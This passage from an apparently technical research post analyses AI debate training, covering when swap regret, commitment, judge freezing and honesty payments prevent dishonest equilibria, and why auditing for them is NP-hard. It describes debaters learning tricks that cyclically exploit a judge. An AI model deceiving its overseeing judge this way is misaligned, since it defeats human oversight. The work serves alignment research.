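| Judge frozen within each phase | No effect | Works if the judge learns equally from all past phases | Many complete training phases |
| Low swap regret | Works if both debaters have it | Fails | Possibly far too many rounds |
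| One player commits first | Works | Fails | The other must reply almost optimally |
| Flat bonus for honesty | Works poorly | Works above 0.12 per player | Payment in every round |
| Payment for staying honest when the other player doesn't | Works | Works | Someone must recognise honest play |

Setting each player's reward to its old payoff minus the other player's makes the rewards exactly opposed. In the matching game, the value of matching then cancels, and every lie lowers the liar's reward by $e$ and raises the opponent's by $e$. This removes the incentive to lie, but it also removes any reason for the debaters to present their arguments in a form that the judge can compare. In the three-trick game, the condition holds with $g = c$, so regrets of 0.01 allow a dishonest weight of at most 5.3%. But the judge's reward now rises when the debater's falls, which is harmless here only because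 the judge has no way to reject an honest argument in this game.

Freezing the judge within each phase of training has no effect on the matching game, because both of its players are debaters. In the three-trick game, the result depends on how the judge is retrained between phases. Suppose the debater fully learns to exploit each frozen judge. If the judge then learns only from the latest phase, it always catches the last trick and falls for the next one. If it learns equally from all past phases, the debater ends up using each trick equally often. For example, if the judge starts with shortcut 2 and ties go to the lower number, the debater uses tricks 1, 2 and 3 in the first three phases. Each shortcut would then catch only a third of past tricks, so the judge switches to full verification, and both players stay honest from then on.

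The cycle can end only if recent phases don't count for much more than old ones in the judge's training data. If each phase counts at least 15% more than the one before, the latest trick always makes up more than 38% of that data, and the cycle never ends. Kim and Lee weight each round twice as heavily as the previous one, which would be enough to keep the cycle going.

As shown earlier, low swap regret removes the lies in the matching game but not the six pairs in the other game. More generally, *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that low swap regret doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players reach.

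Making swap regret small may also take too many rounds to be practical. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) reduces the number of rounds from roughly $N$, the number of strategies, to a power of $\ln N$, but the exponent grows like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target swap regret. For the 150-token replies considered earlier, with $\ln N \approx 1{,}620$, reaching a swap regret of 0.05 would take about $10^{64}$ rounds, ignoring constants. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. In sequential games and some others, any learning algorithm can need a number of rounds exponential in the dimension of the strategy space to make swap regret small.

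In the matching game, though, a much weaker guarantee than low swap regret is enough. Each debater only needs low regret against one substitution rule, which replaces every dishonest argument with its honest counterpart and leaves honest arguments alone. If each debater has regret of at most 0.01 against this rule, the dishonest weight is at most 0.02/0.2 = 10%. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues give efficient algorithms for restricted families of substitutions. Applying the rule to debate would require a way to rewrite any misleading argument honestly, which could be hard to build.

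Commitment works in the matching game because any opponent that replies well will match a debater who commits to A, and committing to A− instead would only lower that debater's payoff by $e$. In the three-trick game, commitment backfires. If the judge commits to shortcut 2 slightly more than half the time and shortcut 3 otherwise, the debater's best reply is trick 1, which wins slightly more than half the time. The judge catches it in the remaining rounds and earns almost 0.5, compared with 0.38 for verifying everything. The judge does better by letting a trick sometimes succeed, because it earns more from catching tricks than from preventing them.

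This changes when the judge gets a high reward for accepting honest arguments. If using a shortcut on an honest argument gives the judge a reward of 0.9, its best strategy is to commit to using all three shortcuts equally often, which keeps the debater honest.

The committed player, or leader, also has to keep its strategy fixed. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that any reasonable learner facing a fixed leader learns to reply optimally. But *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) cites a result that a leader can earn more than its commitment payoff against some no-regret learners. Buzaglo and colleagues note that low swap regret makes a learner harder to manipulate.

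### Paying for honesty

A flat bonus for honesty rules out dishonest equilibria in the three-trick game once it raises both players' $c$ above 1/2. If the players' honest payoffs differ, their sum must exceed 1, so a developer could leave the debater's at 0.38 and raise only the judge's above 0.62, for instance by making verification easier. A larger bonus also strengthens the guarantee. With regrets of 0.01, the dishonest weight can reach 20% at $c = 0.55$ but only 5% at $c = 0.7$. In the matching game, a flat bonus has the same effect as a higher penalty for lying, so it reduces dishonesty only slowly.

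Payments can be much more efficient if they depend on what the other player does. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) pick a target Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. They pay each player a small bonus for following it, plus compensation whenever someone else departs from it. This makes following the target strictly dominant, so low external regret is enough to lead players to it. Departures become rare, and the average payment shrinks towards zero.

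In both small games, the small constant bonus is unnecessary because a player who deviates alone from the honest target already loses by doing so. In the three-trick game, the developer can pay an honest player 0.82 whenever the other player is dishonest. Honesty then earns 1.2 in those rounds, compared with at most 1 for a trick or shortcut. If regret, including payments, is at most 0.01, each player is dishonest at most 5% of the time, and the average payment to each is at most about 0.04. In the matching game, the developer can get the same 5% limit by paying a debater 1.2 when it uses A and its opponent doesn't.

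Recognising honesty is the obvious problem, since debate was meant for questions that people can't check. A developer could thoroughly audit a random 1% of debates and multiply the rewards for honesty in those debates by 100. But a reward of 82 in a game whose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 would make the training signal very noisy.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget for such payments is enough, because the players can return to a worse equilibrium once the money runs out. The payments therefore have to remain on offer throughout training. They also prove that in some sequential games, no constant cap on the payment per round is enough if the payer sees only the moves made and not the full policies.

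Yorulmaz and Başar extend the method to games where the payer has to learn the payoffs. Their average payment over $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. They tested the method on a two-player coordination game and small poker games.

### Why auditing large games is hard

With two or three players, the linear program takes polynomial time in the number of listed strategies, but the table of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players. Barman and Ligett study many-player games whose payoffs are given by a short formula instead of a table. Finding some CCE of such a game is often easy, but they prove that even deciding whether any CCE has a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard. The result also holds for CEs and, with a randomised reduction, for sufficiently accurate approximate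 CCEs.

The proof starts from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any outcome reaches a certain total payoff. It splits each outcome's total equally among the players and adds a safe option for each player. Everyone choosing the safe option is always a poor equilibrium. If some outcome of the original game reaches the required total, that outcome is also an equilibrium. Otherwise, everyone chooses the safe option in every CCE.

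The same construction applies to honesty if we call the safe option honest and every other option dishonest. The largest dishonest weight is then 1 if the required total is reachable and 0 if it isn't, so even telling 0 from 1 is NP-hard.

Debate has few players but an enormous number of strategies, and a simpler argument shows that testing for dishonest equilibria is hard there too. Suppose a frozen judge can be any efficient program, an honest text earns 0.5, and a false text earns 1 if it convinces the judge. A dishonest coarse correlated equilibrium then exists exactly when some false text convinces the judge. Testing for one is NP-hard because it is NP-hard to decide whether a program accepts at least one input of a given length.

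These are worst-case results, and typical games may be easier and safer. Monnot and Piliouras show that the worst CCE can be arbitrarily worse than the worst Nash equilibrium once a player has three strategies, but most of the million random three-by-three games they generated had little or no gap. Debate games aren't random, though, and training searches for strategies that exploit their structure.

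Barman and Ligett also show that the problem is tractable if a certain search is tractable. Their algorithm builds a good equilibrium one outcome at a time. It tracks how much each player would gain from each deviation, then searches for an outcome with a high total payoff that also reduces the gains that are too large.

An auditor could run the same loop but maximize dishonesty instead of total payoff, training all the players together under the constraint that none of them would gain by switching to another policy. The auditor would then add any new policies to the list for the linear program. Finding none is evidence of safety but not proof, because the training may have missed a dishonest equilibrium. A proof would need weights like those in the dual certificate and an argument that the inequality holds for every policy the players could learn.
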